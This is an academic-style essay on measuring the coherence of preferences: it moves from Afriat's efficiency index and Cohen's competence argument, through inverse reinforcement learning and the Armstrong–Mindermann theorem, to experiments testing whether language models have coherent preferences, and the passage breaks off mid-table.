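Economists can measure how badly someone's choices fail to fit together, which a cycle doesn't show. They give people a budget to spend at various prices. Suppose tea costs $1 a cup and cake $2 a slice, and a woman with $10 buys 2 cups and 4 slices. The next day tea costs $2 and cake $1, and she spends $10 on 4 cups and 2 slices.

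| | Cost of 2 cups and 4 slices | Cost of 4 cups and 2 slices |
|---|---|---|
| First day: tea $1, cake $2 | $10 (she buys this) | $8 |
| Second day: tea $2, cake $1 | $8 | $10 (she buys this) |

On the first day she could have bought the second day's basket and kept $2. If she always prefers more tea or cake to less, she must prefer the first day's basket. But on the second day she could have bought the first day's basket and kept $2, and she chose the second day's instead, so no single ranking of baskets fits both purchases.

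The economist Sydney Afriat suggested measuring an inconsistency like this by how much of her budget we have to disregard to remove it. Suppose we count her as preferring what she bought only to baskets that would have cost less than a fraction e of the $10 she spent. If e is 0.9, the limit is $9, so the other basket, at $8, still counts. If e is 0.8, the limit is $8, so that basket no longer counts and the conflict disappears. Her efficiency index is the largest e that leaves no conflict, which is 0.8. Someone whose choices fit a ranking perfectly has an index of 1. Roughly, an index of 0.8 means that her inconsistency could be costing her up to a fifth of what she spends.

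Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used the index in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014) to study 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each participant divided 25 budgets between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal chances. The exchange rate between the accounts varied. The average index was 0.881, so the experimenters had to disregard about 12 per cent of a typical budget to make someone's choices consistent. Younger, richer and better-educated people had higher scores on average, and so did men. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after adjustment for differences in income and education. The score therefore seems to measure something that matters outside the laboratory, though this doesn't show that coherence made people richer.

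A high score is little evidence of coherence unless an incoherent person would have scored lower. If every budget in an experiment is larger than the one before and the prices never change, nobody can contradict herself, and everyone scores 1. Even when the budget lines cross, a few budgets may not be enough to reveal incoherence. In the example of tea and cake, the woman contradicts herself only if each day she chooses from the third of the budget line that she could have afforded on the other day with money to spare. If she picked a point on each line at random, she would contradict herself with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so someone with no preferences would pass the test eight times out of nine.

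Economists therefore simulate people who choose at random, as Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987, and check how often the experiment detects contradictions in their choices. With 25 budgets that cross one another in many places, random choosers almost always contradict themselves, and their scores are typically well below those of the Dutch participants. Compared with these scores, the figure of 0.881 shows that the participants' choices had a good deal of structure, though it doesn't show whether the structure came from what they wanted.

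For example, someone who put all her money in the left-hand account every time would score 1, because her choices fit a ranking by the amount in that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so when the left-hand account was more expensive, she could have had the same chance of a larger prize by putting everything in the other one. Choi and colleagues therefore also checked whether participants passed up such improvements. They had to assume that people prefer more money to less and don't care which account it comes from, which coherence doesn't require.

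### Cohen on competence and error

Many psychologists concluded from such experiments, and from similar ones on reasoning, that people are systematically irrational. The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could show this. He based his argument on where the standards of good reasoning come from, not, as Davidson did, on what it takes to have beliefs.

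Cohen compared reasoning with grammar. English speakers often make grammatical mistakes, but nobody could discover that they all have the wrong grammar, because their considered judgements about which sentences sound right determine what the grammar is. Cohen thought that standards of reasoning rest on ordinary people's considered judgements in the same way. Philosophers arrive at principles of reasoning by fitting these intuitions into a system. Psychologists have to start from the same intuitions to describe people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen called their competence, so their description must agree with the philosophers' standard. An experiment can show that people sometimes fail to use their competence, through inattention or an illusion, or that they haven't learned some mathematics. Cohen thought that any other apparent error in reasoning was the experimenter's mistake.

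One of Cohen's examples was a problem about a taxi. Of the taxis in a city, 85 per cent belong to one company and 15 per cent to another. A witness to an accident says that the taxi belonged to the smaller company, and tests show that he is right 80 per cent of the time. Most people put the probability that he is right at 80 per cent. The psychologists' answer was

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41 per cent,

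because the larger company has so many more taxis for him to misidentify. Cohen replied that if 80 per cent of the witness's statements are true, then 80 per cent is the correct answer. The psychologists had meant that he recognises 80 per cent of each company's taxis, which is a different thing. This is a good example of charity at work, and of the assumption that participants see a question as the experimenter does. Later experimenters can check the point by wording the problem so that it has only one reading.

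Cohen's general argument is less convincing. In a reply published alongside it, Kahneman complained that Cohen left room only for "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". Richard Nisbett and the philosopher Stephen Stich had already raised a more basic difficulty in 1980. Many people believe that after a run of black at roulette, red is more likely, and some would still believe it after careful thought. If considered intuitions set the standard, this reasoning is correct for those people. We would rather say that they are still wrong. Stich and Nisbett suggested that we look to experts instead, but then the standard may not match ordinary people's competence, and an experiment could show that it doesn't.

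Cohen could answer that people who reflected long enough, and on enough cases, would give up the gambler's belief. He may be right about roulette, since the belief conflicts with other things most people accept about wheels. It is harder to say where reflection would lead people on preferences. Most of Tversky's students said that people are and should be transitive, and Tversky cites a study of business executives who tended to revise their intransitive choices when they noticed them. On Cohen's view, these judgements would make transitivity part of their competence and their cycles lapses. But the student who first blamed his cycles on a mistake also thought that the rule behind them was a reasonable way to choose. He hadn't noticed that he would have to give up one of these opinions, and his intuitions didn't settle which one.

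## Can a machine learn what people want without assuming they are rational?

Tversky could ask his students why they had chosen as they did, but a machine that plans someone's meals or drives among other cars usually has only a record of what people did. It needs a rule for inferring what they wanted from that record, and most of the rules engineers use assume that people are roughly rational. The experiments on people make this assumption look unsafe, so it would be better if a machine could learn from behaviour both how rational people are and what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it can't learn both from behaviour alone.

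### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formally introduced the problem in 2000, wanted both to model how people and animals learn and to give machines reward functions that would let them do a task well. For the second aim, the reward function doesn't have to match what anyone wants, as long as the machine does its task well, such as driving a car safely. The match matters a great deal, however, if the machine is supposed to serve a particular person.

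A reward function does the job that utilities did for Ramsey. The machine also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's rewards lead to his actions. The simplest is that he always takes the best action. Engineers more often assume Boltzmann rationality, on which he takes better actions more often:

P(a|s) = e^(βQ(s,a)) / Σ e^(βQ(s,b)).

Here P(a|s) is the probability that he takes action a in situation s. Q(s,a) is the value of that action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted future reward he can expect if he acts as well as possible from then on. The number β measures how reliably he picks better actions. The sum runs over every action b open to him, so the probabilities add up to 1.

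Suppose a man values cake at 2 and fruit at 1. If β is 0, he orders each half the time. If β is 1, he orders cake 73 per cent of the time, and if β is 3, 95 per cent. A machine that sees him order cake on 27 nights out of 30 can infer that β times the difference in value is ln(27/3), or about 2.2. It can't tell whether he is fairly reliable and slightly prefers cake or less reliable and strongly prefers it. But as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, misjudging his randomness only multiplies all his rewards by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged.

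The formula is a mild form of charity, since it allows mistakes but makes large ones rarer than small ones. It also gives each option a single value, so it cannot represent a cyclic preference. Suppose the woman in the café takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, each 18 times out of 20. The best fit gives all three drinks the same value. The machine would therefore model her choices as random, although anyone who noticed the cycle could predict nine tenths of them.

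Some methods never collect the evidence that would reveal a cycle in someone's preferences. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a method in which the computer infers whatever preferences follow by transitivity instead of asking about them. Once the woman had chosen tea over coffee and coffee over juice, it would not ask her about juice and tea, so her final ranking would be transitive even if she preferred juice to tea.

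### Three explanations of a man who orders cake

Armstrong and Mindermann split the explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R describes what he wants. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, which assigns an action to every situation, so it contains all his rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with his policy π if p(R) = π.

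Suppose the man now orders cake every night, although he could have fruit. If we count fruit as 0, each of these explanations fits.

| Explanation | Reward from cake tonight | Reward from cake later | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes cake and is rational | 1 | 0 | Highest total |
| He values his health but is impulsive | 1 | −3 | Highest reward tonight |
| He hates cake and is anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Lowest total |

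A machine built to serve him should bring cake if he likes it and is rational, and fruit if either of the other explanations is true.

Watching a man for longer would not be enough for a machine to learn what he wants. If he asks the waiter every morning to hide the cake menu that evening, this suggests that he is impulsive, but his behaviour could also be explained by a liking for both cake and giving waiters odd instructions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return the policy. Asking the man what he wants would not settle the matter either, since his answers are behaviour too. For example, an anti-rational man who hated cake and wanted the machine to know it would say that he loved it.

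The theorem assumes that the machine already has data on what the man would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short argument for a similar conclusion. Suppose the man likes cake in one possible world and hates it in another, but the records of his behaviour are the same in both. Any procedure that uses only those records is equally likely to answer "he likes cake" in both worlds. Its chances of being right in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time.

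Hedging doesn't solve this problem. If the machine tosses a coin between cake and fruit, it loses on average half of the most it could have lost, whichever he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss, because every strategy falls short by at least half the largest possible amount under some reward function.

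### Why the simplest explanation need not be right

The anti-rational man seems contrived, and a scientist would normally prefer a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether a preference for simplicity would lead the machine to the right pair of planner and reward function. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Their clearest result concerns reversing the signs. Given any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

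(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R),

so reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves behaviour as it was. Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer. The explanation on which the man hates cake and does the opposite of what he wants is therefore about as simple as the one on which he likes cake and is rational. Whatever the right explanation is, it has a mirror image of this kind.

Other pairs are useless even though they are about as simple as any pair could be. In one, the man wants nothing, and the planner produces his actual behaviour regardless. In another, he gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever he does, like the utility function that makes a stone rational. Every pair that fits his behaviour has to contain everything he does, so containing it doesn't make these two more complicated than the rest. Suppose the shortest program for his behaviour works by calculating how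 to get the most cake. The machine can treat that whole calculation as the planner and set all his rewards to zero, which makes the program only a few characters longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the right pair is more complex than these useless ones, because it has to separate the man's biases from his wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of someone's biases would have to include many such details. The claim that the right pair is more complex is plausible, but they offer it as a conjecture. The case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the reversed signs already show that a machine can't use simplicity to work out whether the man loves cake or hates it.

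One weakness is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the right pair had the shortest program, but only if they already knew which pair was right, so this would not help a machine find out.

### Normative assumptions and charity

People judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. If a machine assumes that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, it can dismiss the anti-rational man. To decide whether the other man is impulsive, it might also assume that most people care about their health.

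Looking inside a person's head might supply some of the information that behaviour leaves out. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she matches his bet. She may want his money and be judging his cards by the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want to let him win, and be judging his cards by his confidence. She makes the same move either way. An observer who could follow her reasoning might learn what she wanted, but he would first have to solve another problem of interpretation by working out which processes in her brain were about Bob's cards and which were about his manner.

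Much like Davidson's radical interpreter and Ramsey's observer, a machine has to work out both how rational the man is and what he wants, and it must assume something about the first before it can learn the second from his behaviour. The theorem is also a problem for the methodological view of charity, on which evidence may always overturn the assumption that someone is rational. Behaviour alone could not show that a man was anti-rational instead of rational with the opposite desires.

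But the theorem concerns what a machine can infer, whereas Davidson's claim concerns what preferences are. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the man has some reward function and ask whether anyone could discover it. Their proof doesn't rule out that he hates cake and orders it every night of his life. Davidson would say that no such man is possible, because a state that made someone seek out cake, praise it and miss it when it was gone would be a liking for cake. On this view, the two explanations with opposite signs describe the same man, just as "two metres above the floor" and "one metre below the ceiling" can describe the same shelf. This is persuasive for a complete reversal, unless hating cake involves something that behaviour doesn't reveal, such as how it tastes to him.

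The impulsive man, who wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation and perhaps regrets it, has attitudes as coherent as those of a man who simply likes cake. Davidson's principle of charity allows both explanations, so it doesn't help the machine decide what to bring. Even if constitutive rationality is true, it rules out only the most extreme planners, and the machine needs much more specific assumptions about people. The theorem also doesn't show that constitutive rationality is true. We may need to assume that people are roughly rational in order to learn what they want, even if rationality isn't part of what it is to want something.

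### Learning people's biases

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already tried to infer biases and preferences together. One bias they considered was hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd when it is d days away. If k is 1, $100 today is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.2 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, then changes her mind when day 30 arrives and takes the $100.

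In the main example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated person can eat at a doughnut shop or a vegetarian café, and she visits the doughnut shop on two trips out of three. A model that allows only random mistakes infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model also takes into account how close her routes took her to the tempting doughnut shop, and gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. This probability rises if the researchers initially assume that large random errors are less likely, so the answer depends partly on their assumptions about noise.

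They also asked 120 people to explain similar journeys. The participants, who had already seen evidence that the traveller liked the vegetarian café, rated explanations that mentioned temptation most highly. This suggests that the model includes some of our normative assumptions. It can't show that those assumptions are true, because the participants were interpreting behaviour too.

The model also allows for false beliefs. A person who walks to a closed noodle shop may not know that it is closed, and our man may order cake because he thinks it is good for him. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an observer can only partly infer from an agent's behaviour how the agent believes the world works, so the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do when circumstances change.

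Evans and colleagues had to choose in advance which biases to include. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, warn that assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. For example, a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, works late and still misses the deadline probably underestimated how long it would take. A machine that explained all her behavior by hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night.

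They tried to learn the planner from data with a neural network. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to make some assumptions, including that people plan the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't exclude a planner with reversed signs, so they also assumed either that the planner is close to optimal or that the machine knows what people want in some of the tasks. They tested the method on twelve kinds of simulated people, some rational and some biased, who moved around small mazes. They measured how much of the available reward a machine would obtain for these people if it acted on what it had inferred.

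| What the machine assumes | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| People are perfectly rational | 67% |
| People are Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| It knows the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 examples, and learns the planner from them | 90% |
| The planner starts out close to optimal, and it learns planner and rewards together | 86% |
| Nothing about how rational people are, and it learns planner and rewards together | 3% |

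When the walls of the maze moved, the machine that assumed nothing about rationality predicted 72 per cent of a rational person's moves, against 64 per cent for the machine that started from a nearly optimal planner. But the first machine had learned almost nothing about what people wanted, as the theorem would lead us to expect.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successes. Their neural network planned only approximately, and this lost more reward than learning the biases gained. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an exact planner with the right assumptions obtained 98 per cent of the reward, while the learned planners obtained about 87 per cent. The researchers had also chosen the simulated people's rewards themselves. With real people, someone would have to specify what those people wanted in the 7,000 examples, and that would itself be a normative assumption.

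A person's biases sometimes make his preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two prizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids both, so his behaviour doesn't reveal which he values more, whereas an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But the machine can learn from this only if it correctly models him as an optimist.

Behaviour can even be evidence of a bias if the machine assumes people can have only certain rewards. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver who notices some kinds of obstacle more than others. In one situation, the researchers could not reproduce his driving by adjusting his rewards, even when they also adjusted his randomness and discount rate. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow any reward function, including one that rewards the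 driver for steering exactly as he did.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

No list of biases will be complete, so it matters how much error a slightly wrong model causes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the standard models. If a machine assumes that people are perfectly rational, any departure from perfect rationality can mislead it. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, it will still learn what would be best for someone, as long as that person takes the best action more often than any other.

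Ranking the other options correctly is harder than finding the best one. Suppose a man orders cake on 60 per cent of nights, cheese on 30 per cent and fruit on 10 per cent. He likes cake best and fruit second, but he orders cheese more often than fruit because it comes first on the menu. The machine will correctly bring him cake, but when the cake runs out it will bring him cheese instead of fruit. Skalse and Abate prove that the machine is guaranteed to infer the whole ranking correctly only if his behaviour fits the Boltzmann formula exactly, although the machine may assume the wrong value of β. The model fails even to find the impulsive man's best option, because he chooses his worst option most often.

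None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate. Suppose a man is indifferent between cake tonight, worth 1 to him, and an improvement in his health in ten days. If each day's delay reduces the value of a reward by 20 per cent, the improvement must be worth 1/0.8¹⁰, or about 9.3, when it arrives. A machine that assumed 10 per cent would calculate its value as 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9, and would give up the improvement for three cakes on the same day. People may not discount at a constant rate, so *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the theory to hyperbolic discounting and works out how much behaviour then leaves undetermined about a person's preferences.

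These results require the machine to get the best policy or the whole ranking exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measured the size of the errors and found that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large ones in the rewards. For example, a man might order cake on 51 nights out of 100 and fruit on the rest. If he ordered cake on two of those nights only because the waiter mentioned it first, the machine has his preference backwards. This hardly matters if he doesn't care much about dessert, but it does if he cares a lot and is very erratic. The machine can't distinguish these cases, because it can infer only β times the difference in value.

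These results show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that a wrong model of people can cause large errors and that a more accurate one reduces them. But Skalse and Abate think that no such model will ever be completely accurate. A wrong model can also go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that it still yields a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own.

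### Is there a fixed reward function to find?

All these methods look for one reward function behind a person's choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers someone whose preferences are incomplete, like the person who couldn't compare the pyramids with the giant panda. If a machine makes her choose, she may choose differently on different days, and her answers will then look like those of someone who has a complete ranking but makes mistakes, although she has made none. A machine could avoid this misreading by letting people decline to answer, as Dohmen and Gerasimou did.

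People's choices also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods of allowing for people's mistakes assumed that people behave the same way throughout. The participants in Davidson and Carlsmith's experiment became more consistent over time, so a machine that gave their first session as much weight as their last would have underestimated how consistent they became. A machine could also go wrong by describing the options differently from the person choosing. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show that neglecting people's concepts can lead to systematic errors about their values. If our man thinks of carrot cake as a vegetable dish, his order may express a concern for his health.

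*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) rejects the search. On this theory, people complete patterns learned from their society, and acting rationally is one of those patterns. Its proponents argue that it explains the same behaviour with fewer assumptions, because it needs neither a mechanism for maximising utility nor a utility function for each context. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity is a poor guide here. A theory that predicted everything the man did from learned patterns would resemble their planner that ignores the reward function. Even if it predicted perfectly that he would order cake, someone would still have to decide whether he wants it.

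## Do language models have preferences whose coherence can be tested?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then usually train it to behave like a helpful assistant. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions, such as whether it would rather receive a kayak or $500,000, and count the cycles in its answers, as Tversky did with his students.

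Nobody doubted that Tversky's students wanted things, but a language model may want nothing, in which case its answers reveal no preferences, coherent or otherwise. Constitutive rationality makes it hard to separate whether a model has preferences from whether they are coherent, because a system whose choices fitted no pattern would have no preferences to test. A pattern isn't enough to show preferences, since a ranking of mountains by height also satisfies the axioms. A researcher who counts cycles in a model's choices therefore also needs some reason to think that its answers express preferences. Until she has one, "choosing" an option can mean only that the model prints the option's label or starts the task it describes.

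### Could a language model want anything?

Interpretationists would say that a language model wants things if attributing desires to it explains its behaviour well. As Lederman and Mahowald emphasise in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, this doesn't require anyone to locate a desire in the network, and the model doesn't have to be conscious or even intelligent.

How good an explanation is depends partly on its rivals. Lederman and Mahowald consider a rival view, which they call bibliotechnism, that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no attitudes of its own. Lederman and Mahowald think this view can account for meaningful new sentences, although these seem to be a problem for it. If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare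 because of where the words came from. A more complex machine might swap one name for another and print "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false, but it is still meaningful because the machine took both its words and its structure from sentences that people wrote.

New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. A model can invent something, name it and keep using the name. The name can't inherit its reference from human writing, because nobody had used it for that thing before. If the model intends the name to refer to its invention, that intention explains the reference. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

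This is evidence for an intention to refer, which is very different from a preference for money over kayaks. A bibliotechnist can still say that a model that prints "I'd rather have the money" is reproducing what people usually say. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that models satisfy key conditions from several philosophical theories of representation. Preferences also depend on dispositions to act, since a map can represent the world without wanting anything.

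Anandi Hattiangadi, who argued together with Stefánsson that decision theory can't reveal what Karla believes, also denies that language models have the attitudes that would give their words meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue from two premises. The first is that words have meaning on a given occasion only because of the speaker's intentions and other attitudes. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Most people would still call what she said false, so her intention seems to fix its meaning. The second premise is that language models lack such attitudes, given how they learn and process text. If both premises are true, the models' outputs mean nothing, although people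 can still learn from them.

Lederman and Mahowald argue that because a model's words seem to refer, there may be intentions behind them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reason in the opposite direction, concluding that the words mean nothing because the model has no intentions. An interpretationist will reject the premise that the model has no intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

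Their first premise does less damage to tests of preference than it may seem to. The dog in Kendall and Babington Smith's data chose meat over biscuit without saying anything. Similarly, if a model reliably took up one kind of task and avoided another, an observer could treat this as evidence of a preference, whether or not the letter "A" it printed meant anything. The comparison is limited, though, because the dog got the food it chose, while a model that prints "A" when asked about kayaks doesn't get a kayak.

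### Evidence from inside the network

Davidson's interpreter works only from behaviour, while Lewis's knows all the physical facts about Karl. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out this difference and proposes interpreting AI systems by their internal mechanisms as well as their behaviour. Researchers can do this better with a language model than with a person like Karl, because they can record every number the network computes. Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant beliefs, goals and other attitudes.

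He stresses that finding concepts inside a network doesn't show what thought they form. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the network might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the whole thought doesn't show the system's attitude to it, because a system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened, want one to happen, or suppose that one has happened for the sake of argument.

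This makes it hard to tell a desire from a belief about what is desirable. Suppose a researcher finds a pattern of activity that grows stronger as the outcomes in a prompt get better. The pattern might equally reflect how much the model wants each outcome or how much it expects people to want it. To tell these apart, the researcher could look for outcomes that people value and the model avoids, or change the activity directly and see whether the model's choices change.

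Chalmers also suggests avoiding some disputes about minds by speaking of "generalised" attitudes, which needn't be mental states. A thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, even if it doesn't believe or want anything in the ordinary sense. Researchers can then study a model's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. But this standard is so low that having a goal implies little coherence, since a thermostat has only one goal, which has no others to conflict with.

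### Network, conversation or character

A cycle is incoherent only if the same agent holds all three preferences. With the woman in the café, the agent was obvious, and the worry was that she might have changed between Monday and Wednesday. With a language model, it isn't obvious which thing could be the agent. Three candidates are:

- the trained network, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same from one conversation to the next;
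- a single conversation, in which everything printed so far influences what comes next;
- a character, such as the helpful assistant, which the network can play in many conversations.

Chalmers's distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes bears on this choice. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because she has it even when asleep. A judgement she is making now is occurrent. He suggests that a neural network's dispositional attitudes would be in its weights and its occurrent ones in its momentary activity. If so, the network could have lasting preferences, while each conversation would have only the ones active in it.

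But one network can produce very different rankings. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) told Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician and asked for its preferences. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. A researcher who mixed all these answers together might find cycles even if each character had a perfectly coherent ranking, for the same reason that Condorcet found them among voters.

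*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises a related doubt about applying economists' tests to language models. The classical theory of revealed preference assumes a single agent who chooses from explicit budgets. In tests on language models, the prompt stands in for the budget and the output for the basket of goods. The comparison may be useful, but it assumes there is a single agent to test.

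The money pump argument also depends on whether we treat the network or a single conversation as the agent. Suppose an investor lets a model manage her savings, and each trade happens in a new conversation. If the model pays for a circle of exchanges like Mr S's, the investor loses money even though no single conversation contains a cycle. She therefore has good reason to care about the network's choices as a whole, whether or not the network is an agent with cyclic preferences.

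A researcher can ask a language model with fixed weights each question in a new conversation, so the model can't have grown tired, learned from earlier questions or changed its tastes in between, as a person might. This is a great advantage over testing people, because defenders of transitivity have relied most on such changes to explain apparent violations. The model's answers may still vary, because it normally picks each word at random from a probability distribution, and because a different prompt may bring out a different character.

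### Preferences over 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether 23 language models, including several leading models at the time, had coherent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and told the model to reply with one letter. The researchers usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they also asked again with the two outcomes swapped.

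They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats an outcome's utility as varying from one occasion to the next around an average. If μ is the average utility of an outcome and σ² its variance, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if x has an average utility 1 higher than y and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

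More capable models, as measured by a standard test of knowledge, made more coherent choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if each choice were a coin toss. Utilities fitted to the more capable models' choices were also better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

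Some of their other results support this conclusion better than the count of cycles does. In a separate test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60 per cent of the time. If a preference also appears in answers to open questions, it is more than a habit of printing one of two letters.

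The researchers also compared a model's utility for an uncertain outcome, such as a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028, with the average of its utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by how likely it thought each was. Jeffrey's theory relates Karla's utility for a picnic to her utilities for a picnic in sunshine and a picnic in rain in the same way. The two figures were closer in larger models. This is evidence that the model's answers about value fit with its answers about probability, which is the sort of background that Davidson thought a preference needs.

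The results were also fairly stable when the researchers changed the questions. In tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they translated the questions into six other languages, changed the phrasing and labels, introduced typing errors, and put long passages of programming text before the question. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. Randomly generated utilities, used as a check, showed no such correlation.

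The growing decisiveness of larger models has been interpreted as a kind of completeness. But the completeness axiom doesn't require decisiveness, since an agent who is indifferent between two options also satisfies it. The test also could not easily have revealed a gap in a model's preferences, because a model that can't compare two outcomes still has to answer A or B.

### A model that always picks the first option

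Even leading models sometimes chose the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o chose A when A was $3,000 and B was a car, and chose A again when the researchers swapped them. Averaged over the two orders, GPT-4o chose each outcome half the time, so it counts as indifferent between them under the random-utility model.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is correct. When they raised the sum to $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. They suggest that a model that has to choose can express indifference by always printing A. They also found that averaging the two orders made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-back choices across a wide range of models.

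GPT-4o's answers do seem to depend on the outcomes. But neither better predictions nor a switch somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000 shows that the model is indifferent. Removing any bias that hides a weak preference should improve predictions too. And if GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, a small bonus should decide its choice, as it would for a person. Suppose it still printed A in both orders when the sum was $5,000. If we counted it as indifferent in both cases, then $3,000 and $5,000 would each be exactly as good as the car, although it presumably prefers $5,000 to $3,000. It would be more natural to say that it has no settled way of comparing cars with money in that range.

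A model's answers can also hide a preference completely. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, look for such preferences in the model's internal scores. Before a model prints a word, it gives every possible word a score, called a logit. The gap between the logits for "A" and "B" determines the odds of printing one rather than the other. Suppose that being first adds 5 to an option's score, and that being x rather than y adds 1. When x is first, its score is higher by 5 + 1 = 6, so the odds of the model choosing it are about 403 to 1. When y is first, its score is still higher by 5 − 1 = 4, so the odds of the model choosing y are about 55 to 1.

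Buchanan and Foster's correction takes half the difference between the two gaps, ½ × (6 − 4) = 1, which removes the effect of position and leaves odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of x. The same behaviour can therefore support three different conclusions.

| How the researcher treats the answers | What she finds |
|---|---|
| Asks about each pair once, in a random order | Choices that look like coin-tossing, with about a quarter of triples cyclic |
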